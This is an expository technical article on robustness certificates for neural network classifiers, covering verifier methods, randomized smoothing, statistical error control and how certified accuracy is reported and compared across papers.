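# What certified accuracy and pointwise robustness certificates allow an assessor to claim

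## What a robustness certificate for a single input proves

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "car" or "stop sign". Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through layers of simple arithmetic with coefficients learned from examples. A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier returns the same label for one given input and for every other input that differs from it by no more than a stated amount. Assessors, the people or bodies who judge evidence about a system, attempt this proof for each input in a test set and report the share of attempts that succeed. The conclusions they can draw from that share about the system in use depend first on what a single certificate proves.

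Interest in these proofs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks misclassify images by adding a hardly perceptible change. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers then published attacks, defences against those attacks, and stronger attacks, a sequence that Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call a cat-and-mouse game in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. Testing a defence shows only that it withstands the attacks tried, whereas a certificate rules out every attack within the stated limit, including those not yet invented.

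### Distance, radius and the formula

A network takes a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels as a vector, x, of 784 brightness values, one per pixel and usually between 0 and 1. A norm measures the size of the difference between two vectors. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The radius, ε, is the largest change that the property covers. The inputs within that distance of x form a ball around x, which is a cube in the maximum norm.

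The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, uses the example of a car picture with a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm. Image files commonly store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so this radius allows every pixel's brightness to change at once by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

Write F(x) for the label that the classifier F returns. F is locally robust at x with radius ε if

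for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ F(x′) = F(x).

Mangal and colleagues use this definition, as do Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. Izza and Marques-Silva define an adversarial example as a counterexample to local robustness, meaning an x′ within distance ε of x for which F(x′) ≠ F(x). The classifier is therefore locally robust at x exactly when no adversarial example exists. The formula does not include the true label of x.

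### A classifier small enough to certify by hand

Take a picture of two pixels, x = (x₁, x₂), and a classifier that computes the score

s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1

and returns label A if the score is positive and label B otherwise. At x = (0.8, 0.5) the score is 2.4 − 2.0 + 1 = 1.4, so the label is A. The decision boundary is the line on which the score is zero.

If each pixel may move by at most ε, the score falls most when x₁ decreases by ε and x₂ increases by ε. It then falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the lowest score in the ball is 1.4 − 7ε. This reaches zero at ε = 0.2, which is the distance from x to the boundary in the maximum norm.

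At a radius of 0.1, the lowest score is 0.7, which is still positive, so every point of the square from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.6) gets label A. This arithmetic is a certificate, and it covers infinitely many inputs that nobody ran through the classifier. At a radius of 0.25, the lowest score is 1.65 − 3.0 + 1 = −0.35, at the corner (0.55, 0.75). That corner gets label B, and one such point is enough to refute the property at this radius.

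In the Euclidean norm, the worst perturbation of size ε moves the input straight toward the boundary and lowers the score by 5ε, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distance to the boundary is therefore 1.4/5 = 0.28. A radius of 0.25, which failed for the square, now succeeds because the Euclidean ball leaves out the square's corners. Nobody can check a claimed radius without knowing which norm it uses.

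Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, did the same exercise on a real network with five inputs, a prototype for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They tried five radii at each of five points. For one point, they found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. For another, they proved robustness at all five radii, up to 0.1, and the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius and about four hours at the largest. A certificate at one point doesn't establish a robust radius at any other, and they concluded that acceptable thresholds have to be set separately for each point.

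*DeepFool* (2015) describes an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters an input's label, such as from "whale" to "turtle" in its opening example. The size of any such change it finds is an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, while a certified radius is a lower limit. In the two-pixel example, both limits are 0.2. For a large network there is often a gap between them, and nobody knows whether a change of a size within that gap could alter the label.

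### How a verifier reaches a proof

When a score is linear, the signs of its coefficients determine the worst point in the ball. This does not work for neural networks, because they apply non-linear functions between their linear layers. The most common of these functions is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

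A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute local robustness at a given input. It is sound if it never reports a proof when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound verifier may still fail to reach a result, for example because it runs out of time.

Soundness matters far more to an assessor than completeness, because an unsound verifier can certify false statements, while an incomplete one only fails to prove some true ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unsound entrant, SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches outward from the promising ones, and declares the property true if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. The worst input may lie outside anything it sampled, so its developer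 describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result marked as wrong or as lacking a counterexample; the winner had one and another tool had 94. Soundness is proved for an algorithm, and the code that implements it can still be unsound because of bugs or rounding errors.

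Three techniques do most of the work, and a toy network with a single input t shows all of them. Let the centre be t = 0 and the radius 1, let the score be

s = 1.5 − max(0, t) − max(0, −t),

and let the label be A as long as s is positive. The two ReLUs add up to |t|, so the true lowest score is 0.5 and the network is locally robust.

Interval bounds require the least computation. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. With t between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so s lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The proof fails because the lower bound is negative. These bounds are correct but loose, because they allow both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which happens for no value of t. Interval methods can handle larger networks than complete methods can, but *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) notes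 that they may fail to prove a property that holds.

Linear relaxation tracks how each quantity depends on the input. Between −1 and 1, the curve max(0, t) lies on or below the straight line (t + 1)/2, and max(0, −t) lies on or below (1 − t)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1 because t cancels, so the two curves add up to at most 1 and s is at least 0.5. This completes the proof without testing any value of t. The relaxation again introduces some slack, because it allows values between the curve and the line that the network never produces.

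Splitting into cases removes the slack. Suppose the score is instead 0.6 − max(0, t) + max(0, t − 0.5). Its true minimum is 0.1, but the relaxation gives only −0.15, because at t = 0.5 the straight line is at 0.75 while the ReLU is 0.5. We can avoid this by treating t ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0 separately. In the first case, the first ReLU is zero and the score is at least 0.6. In the second, that ReLU equals t and the score is at least 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. Branch and bound repeats this process, splitting wherever a bound is too weak and then bounding each new case. It must eventually finish, because once every ReLU is fixed as "on" or "off", the network is linear, and a linear program (an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints) can compute the minimum score exactly.

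Checking every case is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues had 300 ReLUs each. Most patterns don't need to be checked individually, however. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds determined whether the rest were on or off.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which runs linear relaxation inside branch and bound on graphics processors, won the 2026 competition's regular track. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Not all of these problems concern images; some are about controllers or power grids. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, tries an attack and then linear relaxation with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs. Part of that difference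 is due to hardware, as SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, the results suggest that attacks find most of the failures with little computation, and that the more computationally intensive methods are mainly useful for proofs.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Better engineering will not remove all the bad cases. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original argument. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a method that solves them all in polynomial time, and such a method exists only if P = NP.

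Proving NP-completeness requires, in part, showing that every "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample input itself as that proof, but did not explain why its coordinates would be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Fixing this pattern leaves a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

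The other half of the proof shows that the question is as hard as anything in NP by encoding 3-SAT in a ReLU network. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause holds if at least one of its three terms is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, 1 − x computes "not" and 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "or". Summing the clauses computes "and", because the sum reaches the number of clauses only when all of them hold. The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, but the original construction's test for this accepted every value in between as well. The corrected test, max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, is zero only at 0 and 1. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is still this hard for networks with one hidden layer.

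Those results concern general constraints on inputs and outputs. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) extends them to local robustness. For ReLU networks and the maximum norm, deciding whether every input in the ball gets a given class is coNP-complete. coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers have short proofs, and here the proof is an adversarial example. The question is easy for networks without any non-linear function, as the two-pixel classifier suggests. The competition organisers use the 3-SAT construction to test verifiers for bugs, with a benchmark of 100 networks built from formulas with known answers.

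Unless P = NP, no verification method is both quick and exact on every network. This is a worst-case limit, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

### Constant, correct at the centre, correct throughout

People often run together three statements about a ball around a test input:

- the output is constant in the ball;
- the output is correct at the centre;
- the output is correct everywhere in the ball.

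A verifier proves that the model's prediction stays the same throughout a ball around the input. Checking that this prediction is correct at the centre requires a label, which somebody has to supply after looking at the image. Even then, the prediction is correct throughout the ball only if the true label also stays the same there.

A classifier that returns "car" for every input is useless, yet it is locally robust at every input, at every radius and in every norm, and any reasonable verifier would certify it at once. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it would be certified on 100% of the inputs and correct on 10%. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, use the constant function to show that the usual guarantee is only that a prediction does not change. The prediction may be wrong at both the original input and the altered one.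 Izza and Marques-Silva exclude this case by definition, requiring a classifier to return at least two different labels. This hardly solves the problem, since a classifier that returns "car" everywhere except in one tiny region of the input space meets the requirement and is no better.

Suppose the right label for the two-pixel classifier's input at (0.8, 0.5) is B. The certificate at radius 0.1 still holds because the calculation didn't use the right label. It still proves that the classifier returns A on the entire square, but A is now wrong at the centre and at every other point of the square whose right label is B. A certificate at a misclassified input guarantees only that no permitted change to the input will change the label the classifier wrongly gave it, so a sensible count of certificates includes only inputs the classifier labels correctly.

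Wurm distinguishes between specifications that require every input in the ball to get a particular class and those that require every input to get the same class, whichever it is. The Pennsylvania lecture uses the first kind, in which the network must output "car" on the whole ball. If an assessor writes the true label into the specification, a proof shows that the class is constant over the ball and correct at the centre. A misclassified test input fails immediately because it is itself a counterexample. If the specification uses the network's own output, the proof shows only that the class is constant. The two can look identical in a results table, so it is worth checking which one the verifier ran.

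Neither version proves that the classifier is correct throughout the ball. In the two-pixel example, suppose now that the true label is A when x₁ is above 0.75 and B otherwise, so that A is correct at the centre, (0.8, 0.5). The input (0.72, 0.5) lies within 0.1 of the centre and its true label is B, yet the certificate guarantees that the classifier returns A. The classifier is too stable here, because it ignores a small change that alters the true label.

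Balcan and colleagues capture the distinction with two measures of error. What they call stability loss requires every altered input to receive the true label of the original, while true-label loss requires each altered input to receive its own true label. The two agree when no permitted change alters the true label. Mangal and colleagues need this assumption to prove that accuracy under attack never falls below the probability of a correct and certified prediction, because one step of their proof replaces the true label of the altered input with that of the original. They also require inputs with different true labels to lie at least 2ε apart, because a closer pair has a midpoint within ε of both, and that midpoint would need two true labels.

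How believable the assumption is depends on the radius and the task. For a photograph of a car at a radius of 8/255, it seems safe, since nobody would relabel the picture. At a radius of 0.5 in the maximum norm it fails, because with brightness between 0 and 1 the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey image. At radii in between, it depends on which features determine the label. If a diagnosis depends on a faint spot a few pixels wide, even a modest radius might be enough to draw the spot or erase it. A verifier cannot check the assumption, and test data help little because people have labelled the test images but not the altered ones. Mangal and colleagues regard the separation between classes as well supported by experiments, which is encouraging for the kinds of images those experiments covered. For a new task, the assessor has to justify the assumption again, preferably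 by looking at the most extreme images the radius permits.

### From one certificate to a claim about a system in use

An assessor needs several further steps to get from a certificate to a claim about deployed behaviour. Some networks are too large for exact verification, and their certificates come from random sampling and hold only with a given probability. The assessor then calculates certified accuracy, the share of all test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, and decides how to treat inconclusive results. Extending that share to the population from which the test set was drawn requires a statistical bound. To support claims about particular untested inputs, the operator can certify each input as it arrives and withhold the prediction if certification fails. The failure rate in use also depends on which inputs the deployed system receives and how often something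 disturbs them. The proof must hold for the software that runs, with its rounded arithmetic, as well as for the mathematical model of the network. Finally, the assessor has to word the claim, and ISO/IEC 24029, the international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, offers a framework for doing so.

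## Certificates obtained by random sampling

The verifiers described so far analyze a network layer by layer, which takes too much computation for large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that no exact method had at that time handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). It also reports that no method except smoothing had worked on full-size images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works with networks of any size or design. The procedure adds random noise to the input many times, counts the labels the network returns, and calculates a radius from how often the most common label appears. The certificate holds only with a stated probability, and it applies to a modified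 classifier instead of the network itself.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the network F, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier, G, returns the label that F is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

G(x) = the label c that maximises P(F(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The expression N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives its own random change, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer chooses σ and uses the same value for all inputs.

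Suppose that F gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, and that p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that G then returns A for every input closer to x, in the Euclidean norm, than

ε = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable is below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1.

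The proof covers the worst possible base classifier. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of A can fall. It falls most when a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates A from the other labels. The share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this is the worst case, the result holds for any network.

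The two-pixel classifier has such a flat boundary, at a Euclidean distance of 0.28 from (0.8, 0.5). With σ = 0.28, a noisy copy keeps label A with probability Φ(1) = 0.841, and the formula gives a radius of 0.28, which is the true distance. With curved boundaries, the formula can give a radius much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier for which G returns one label everywhere, yet the certified radius at one input is arbitrarily close to zero. On ImageNet the gap was often modest. Among correctly classified and certified images, their attack found an adversarial example within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17%, and within twice the radius for 53%.

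### From counts to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure, CERTIFY, estimates it:

1. It runs F on a few noisy copies of x, usually 100, and takes the commonest label, A, as its guess at G(x).
2. It runs F on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many get label A.
3. From that count it computes a lower bound on p that is true with probability at least 1 − α.
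4. If the bound is above one half, it returns A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the most common label in the first draw may have been the most common partly by luck, so its count in that draw would tend to overstate p. Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which excludes every value of p for which the probability of a count at least this high is α or less.

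Suppose that all 100,000 copies get label A and that α is 0.001. The probability of a unanimous count is p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.001 when p is about 0.99993. This value is the lower bound on p, and it gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 0.95 if σ is 0.25. If only 90,000 copies get label A, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls to 1.26σ, or 0.32.

No count can be better than unanimous, so the number of samples puts a ceiling on the radius. At α = 0.001 the formula gives these ceilings:

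| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

This ceiling explains a drop in published certified accuracy that could be mistaken for a sudden failure of the classifier. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for σ = 0.25, certified accuracy is 49% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at 1.0, because no image could be certified beyond the ceiling of 0.95. A larger σ raises the ceiling, but the added noise obscures more of the image. Accuracy at radius zero fell from 67% to 57% and then 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and 1.0.

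### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier G. If the operator runs the base classifier F directly on each image, without the noise and the vote, the certificate does not apply. An assessor should therefore check that the deployed software includes the smoothing step, with the same σ that was used for certification.

A developer also cannot simply add smoothing to an existing network, because F has to recognise noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with σ = 0.5. At radius zero, smoothing reached a certified accuracy of 63.4% with a network trained on noisy images and 8.4% with one trained only on clean images.

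The error allowance α is a probability over the random draws of noise. If G is not robust at some input, the chance that CERTIFY issues a certificate there is at most α. This is different from the chance that an issued certificate is false. If G were robust nowhere, CERTIFY would issue very few certificates, but all of them would be false.

The deployed system cannot compute G exactly either, so it uses a second sampling procedure, PREDICT, which runs F on n noisy copies and compares the two highest counts. PREDICT returns the leading label if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a 70 to 30 split is uneven enough, but a 60 to 40 split is not. The chance of returning a label other than G(x) is at most α, provided the system draws fresh noise after any attacker has fixed the input. On ImageNet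 with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Those rates are for unaltered images, and an attacker can raise them. Suppose A's share for an input is 0.897, which gives a radius of 1.26σ. A change nine-tenths as large may reduce the share to 0.55. G still returns A, as certified, but if one other label has the rest of the share, PREDICT with 100 copies will abstain about 99 times in 100. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a clear margin. Without this smaller radius, an assessor can say that the system will return the certified label or abstain for any given input within the radius. With α = 0.001 in both procedures, the chance that this is wrong is at most 0.002. A guarantee that permits abstention may be of little use for a system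 that has to give an answer every time, such as one steering a vehicle.

### False certificates in a table of results

When an assessor runs CERTIFY on a fixed test set, the error probabilities add up across inputs. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. It equals 1 only if G is robust at none of the inputs and CERTIFY errs at the full permitted rate on each. The chance of at least one false certificate is then 63%.

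The share of inputs that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies is therefore an estimate, which Cohen and colleagues call "approximate certified accuracy". They also show how to correct it. If Y of m inputs pass, then with confidence 1 − δ over the noise, the true certified accuracy on that test set is at least

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/m) − ln(1/δ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

For 600 passes out of 1,000, with α and δ both 0.001, the correction turns the estimate of 60.0% into a lower bound of 59.4%. On 500 ImageNet images, the corrected and uncorrected curves almost overlapped, and the paper reported the uncorrected figures. Using them seems reasonable as long as α is small. But the correction deals only with the noise, and a claim about unseen inputs needs a further bound.

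An assessor who wants to claim that every certificate in the table is true can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total error allowance by the number of certificates. To keep the chance of any false certificate among 1,000 to at most 0.001, each run of CERTIFY gets an α of 0.000001. The largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify then drops only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

### Stopping early without spending the error twice

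Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to take 100,000 samples for each ImageNet image. At that rate, 50,000 images would occupy one graphics processor for more than 1,500 hours. A few hundred samples are often enough. An assessor could save time by checking the count after 100 samples and continuing only if the radius is too small, but each check adds another chance of being misled by a lucky run. Four checks at α = 0.001 could produce a false certificate with probability up to 0.004.

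*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses the Bonferroni correction to make early stopping valid. The procedure fixes the target radius in advance, then runs up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh samples. Each stage has an error allowance of α/4, so the total cannot exceed α. Sampling stops once a stage's lower bound on p is high enough to certify the target radius, or its upper bound shows that certification is unlikely to succeed. For a target radius equal to σ, the lower bound has to reach 0.841. If all 100 samples in the first stage agree, the lower bound is 0.920 even at the stricter allowance, so the first stage can be enough. The last stage uses 120,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to offset the stricter allowance, so the maximum certifiable radius is practically unchanged.

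In one CIFAR-10 experiment with σ and the target radius both at 0.25, about 75% of the attempts ended in the first stage and 3% reached the last. The average number of samples fell by a factor of 20. The largest reported saving is 55-fold, for an ensemble of ten networks. Savings shrink as the target radius grows.

An assessor needs the correction, or something equivalent, when a claim depends on several random estimates all being right, or when the procedure may stop at the first success among several attempts. A single run with a preset number of samples does not need it, but if that run fails narrowly, the assessor cannot simply add samples and test again, because the first test has already used the full allowed error probability, α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) addresses this with confidence sequences,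 which are bounds that hold at every sample count simultaneously. One version updates the bound only when the count reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allots an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) to each update, so the total never exceeds α however long the sampling lasts. Another version treats the samples as bets against each candidate value of p and discards a value once the winnings reach 1/α times the stake, which happens with probability at most α if that value is the true one. On CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 0.5, the betting version needed 531 samples on average, against 1,976 for the staged procedure.

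### Tighter and cheaper certificates in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work keeps the per-input guarantee and obtains stronger certificates from the same samples. CERTIFY assumes that a single rival label could hold all of the remaining share, 1 − p. Bounding the rivals separately can give a larger radius, but a Bonferroni correction over all 1,000 ImageNet classes reduces the gain. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) groups the classes so that the correction typically covers only three to five groups, with no extra runs of the network. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets σ vary between inputs and proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. The method must certify both the choice of σ and the label, so it adjusts the confidence for two possible errors.

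Other methods save far more computation by giving the certificate a weaker basis. Lin and colleagues run the network once, approximate how its output would vary under noise, and draw samples from the approximation. This reduced the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 seconds to 0.7. The resulting lower bound applies to the approximation, and their own results give reason to doubt that it also holds for the network. At radius zero, an image passes if the network gives the correct label to more than half of its noisy copies. For networks trained without noise, 8.4% of the images passed when the network was run on noisy copies, while 85.4% passed under the approximation. Both figures can't be right, and only the lower one comes from running the network under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that one step of the approximation is accurate when the network's outputs vary little under noise, but this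 doesn't bound the total error for a given network. An assessor should therefore not read α in these results as the probability of a false certificate.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explicitly state the guarantee that their method, ProxC, gives up. ProxC approves an input if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by running the computationally intensive certification once on each of a few hundred unlabelled images from the same distribution as the future inputs. Future inputs then need only the threshold test. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy of 56.1% with 2,000 runs per image. ProxC reached 48.5% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label.

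A false approval occurs when the system approves an input whose label an attacker has changed. The guarantee limits these to 5% of inputs, averaged over future inputs and over the choice of those calibration images. The measured rate in this experiment was 2.3%. The rate can exceed 5% for particular classes or for a particular set of calibration images. For 1,000 inputs, the guarantee allows an expected 50 false approvals, compared with one for ordinary smoothing at α = 0.001.

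## How certified accuracy is computed and reported

After running a verifier or CERTIFY on every test input, the assessor counts the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. For m test inputs x₁, …, xₘ with true labels y₁, …, yₘ, the formula is

certified accuracy at ε = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and F has a certificate at xᵢ with radius ε].

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

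Suppose that an assessor runs a verifier on 1,000 test inputs, with these results:

| Result | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | 50 |
| Correct label, robustness proved | 780 |
| Correct label, counterexample found | 100 |
| Correct label, inconclusive | 70 |

Certified accuracy is the share of the test set on which the classifier is right and provably stays right under every permitted change, here 780/1,000, or 78.0%. Dividing instead by the 950 inputs the classifier gets right gives 82.1%, the share of its correct answers that are proven to hold under those changes.

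The percentage of correctly labeled inputs that have robustness proofs can make a poor classifier look good. If a classifier labels only 500 of 1,000 inputs correctly and has proofs for 450 of those, this percentage is 90.0%, but its certified accuracy is 45.0%. An operator also cannot tell which incoming inputs the classifier labels correctly, so a claim about the whole system needs certified accuracy, which is based on all inputs.

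*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides by all test inputs and describes this as the usual practice. Papers sometimes word the definition ambiguously. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the metric as "the proportion of correctly predicted inputs that are also provably robust", which could mean a share of all test inputs or only of those predicted correctly. The denominator is therefore worth checking before comparing results.

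### A lower bound on robustness

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which the classifier is correct and locally robust, whether or not anyone can prove it. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correctly labelled under a given set of attacks, and clean accuracy is the share labelled correctly without any attack. On the same test inputs,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

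Certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack, which is at most clean accuracy. If a sound verifier proves robustness at an input, the classifier is robust there, so every attack within the radius fails. An input that stays correct under attack was also correct before it, provided that the attacker may leave the input unchanged. For certificates from random sampling, the first inequality holds only up to the error probability.

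In the example, clean accuracy is 95.0%. If attacks find the same 100 counterexamples and no others, empirical robust accuracy is 85.0%. True robust accuracy then lies between 78.0% and 85.0%, depending on how many of the 70 inconclusive inputs are robust. Mangal and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could lower the upper limit.

A low certified accuracy can mean that the network is fragile or that the verifier is too weak to prove its robustness. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compares two CIFAR-10 networks for which this matters a great deal. One comes from adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The other comes from certified training, which also uses a verifier's bounds to make the network easier to verify. As Melis, Martínez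 Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain, attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case training error, while a verifier's bounds give an upper one. At a radius of 2/255 in the maximum norm, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
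| Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |

With up to 600 seconds per image, the verifier proved almost nothing about the adversarially trained network, whose true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. That network may be more robust than the other network or far less so. An assessor can claim substantial robustness only for the other network, but has no grounds for calling the adversarially trained one fragile.

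Changing the verifier can reverse a ranking. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for MTL-IBP, a certified training method that combines attacks with interval bounds. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, an MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 51.4% with an incomplete verifier and 63.2% with branch and bound. An older network trained on interval bounds without attacks reached 52.9%, which puts it ahead if both results come from incomplete verifiers. With branch and bound, the older network would almost certainly fall behind. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained it, attacks reduced its accuracy to 57.5%, which is the most that any sound verifier could certify for the retrained network.

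In general, an assessor can rank two networks measured with different verifiers only if the certified accuracy of one exceeds the empirical robust accuracy of the other on the same inputs. Different time limits can also affect comparisons in this way, although they seem to matter less for networks built to be easy to verify. Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per input to 100 and found the same set of best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. For one training method, SABR, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,585 hours to 227.

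For smoothed classifiers, the choice of formula has a similar effect. CERTIFY abstains when the leading label has less than half of the noisy copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* gives a formula that also uses the runner-up's share and can still certify such an input. With shares of 0.45 and 0.25, for instance, this formula gives a radius of about 0.27σ, before any allowance for sampling error.

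### Norm, radius and choice of test images

Many of the highest published figures come from Lipschitz-bounded networks. Their design guarantees that the scores change by no more than L times the distance the input moves, where L is a known number called the Lipschitz constant. For the two-pixel classifier, L is 5 in the Euclidean norm, and dividing the score by L gave the radius. For a network with several classes, Brau and colleagues give the Euclidean radius as

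ε = M / (√2 L),

where M is the lead of the highest score over the next. The factor √2 allows for the highest score falling while the next one rises. A single run of the network is enough to calculate this radius.

A table of CIFAR-10 results in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists BRONet, a network of this kind, with a certified accuracy of 70.6% at 36/255 in the Euclidean norm, and SABR with 62.6% at 2/255 in the maximum norm. These percentages don't show which network is more robust, because the two certificates cover different changes to the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. Within the Euclidean radius, one value can change by 36 steps out of 255 if the others stay fixed, but if all of them change equally, each can move by only 0.65 of a step. The maximum norm at 2/255 lets every value move by two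 steps at once, a Euclidean distance of 111/255, but no value can move further than that, so neither region contains the other.

Even within one norm, the order can depend on the radius. Hu and colleagues report these CIFAR-10 results in the Euclidean norm, for networks trained without extra data:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
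| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

AOL is last of the three at 36/255 and first at 108/255. A developer who picked the radius after seeing the results could therefore present either AOL or LipNeXt as the best. The assessor should fix the radius beforehand, based on the changes the system has to withstand.

A full curve of certified accuracy against radius makes such crossings visible. The curve takes little extra work with Lipschitz bounds or smoothing, since each input gets its own radius, but with branch and bound the assessor has to run new proofs for every radius. All the points on a curve should belong to the same network, because an operator who deploys one network cannot claim the certified accuracy of another. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with a clean accuracy of 57.0% and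 a certified accuracy of 41.2%. They trained another for a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

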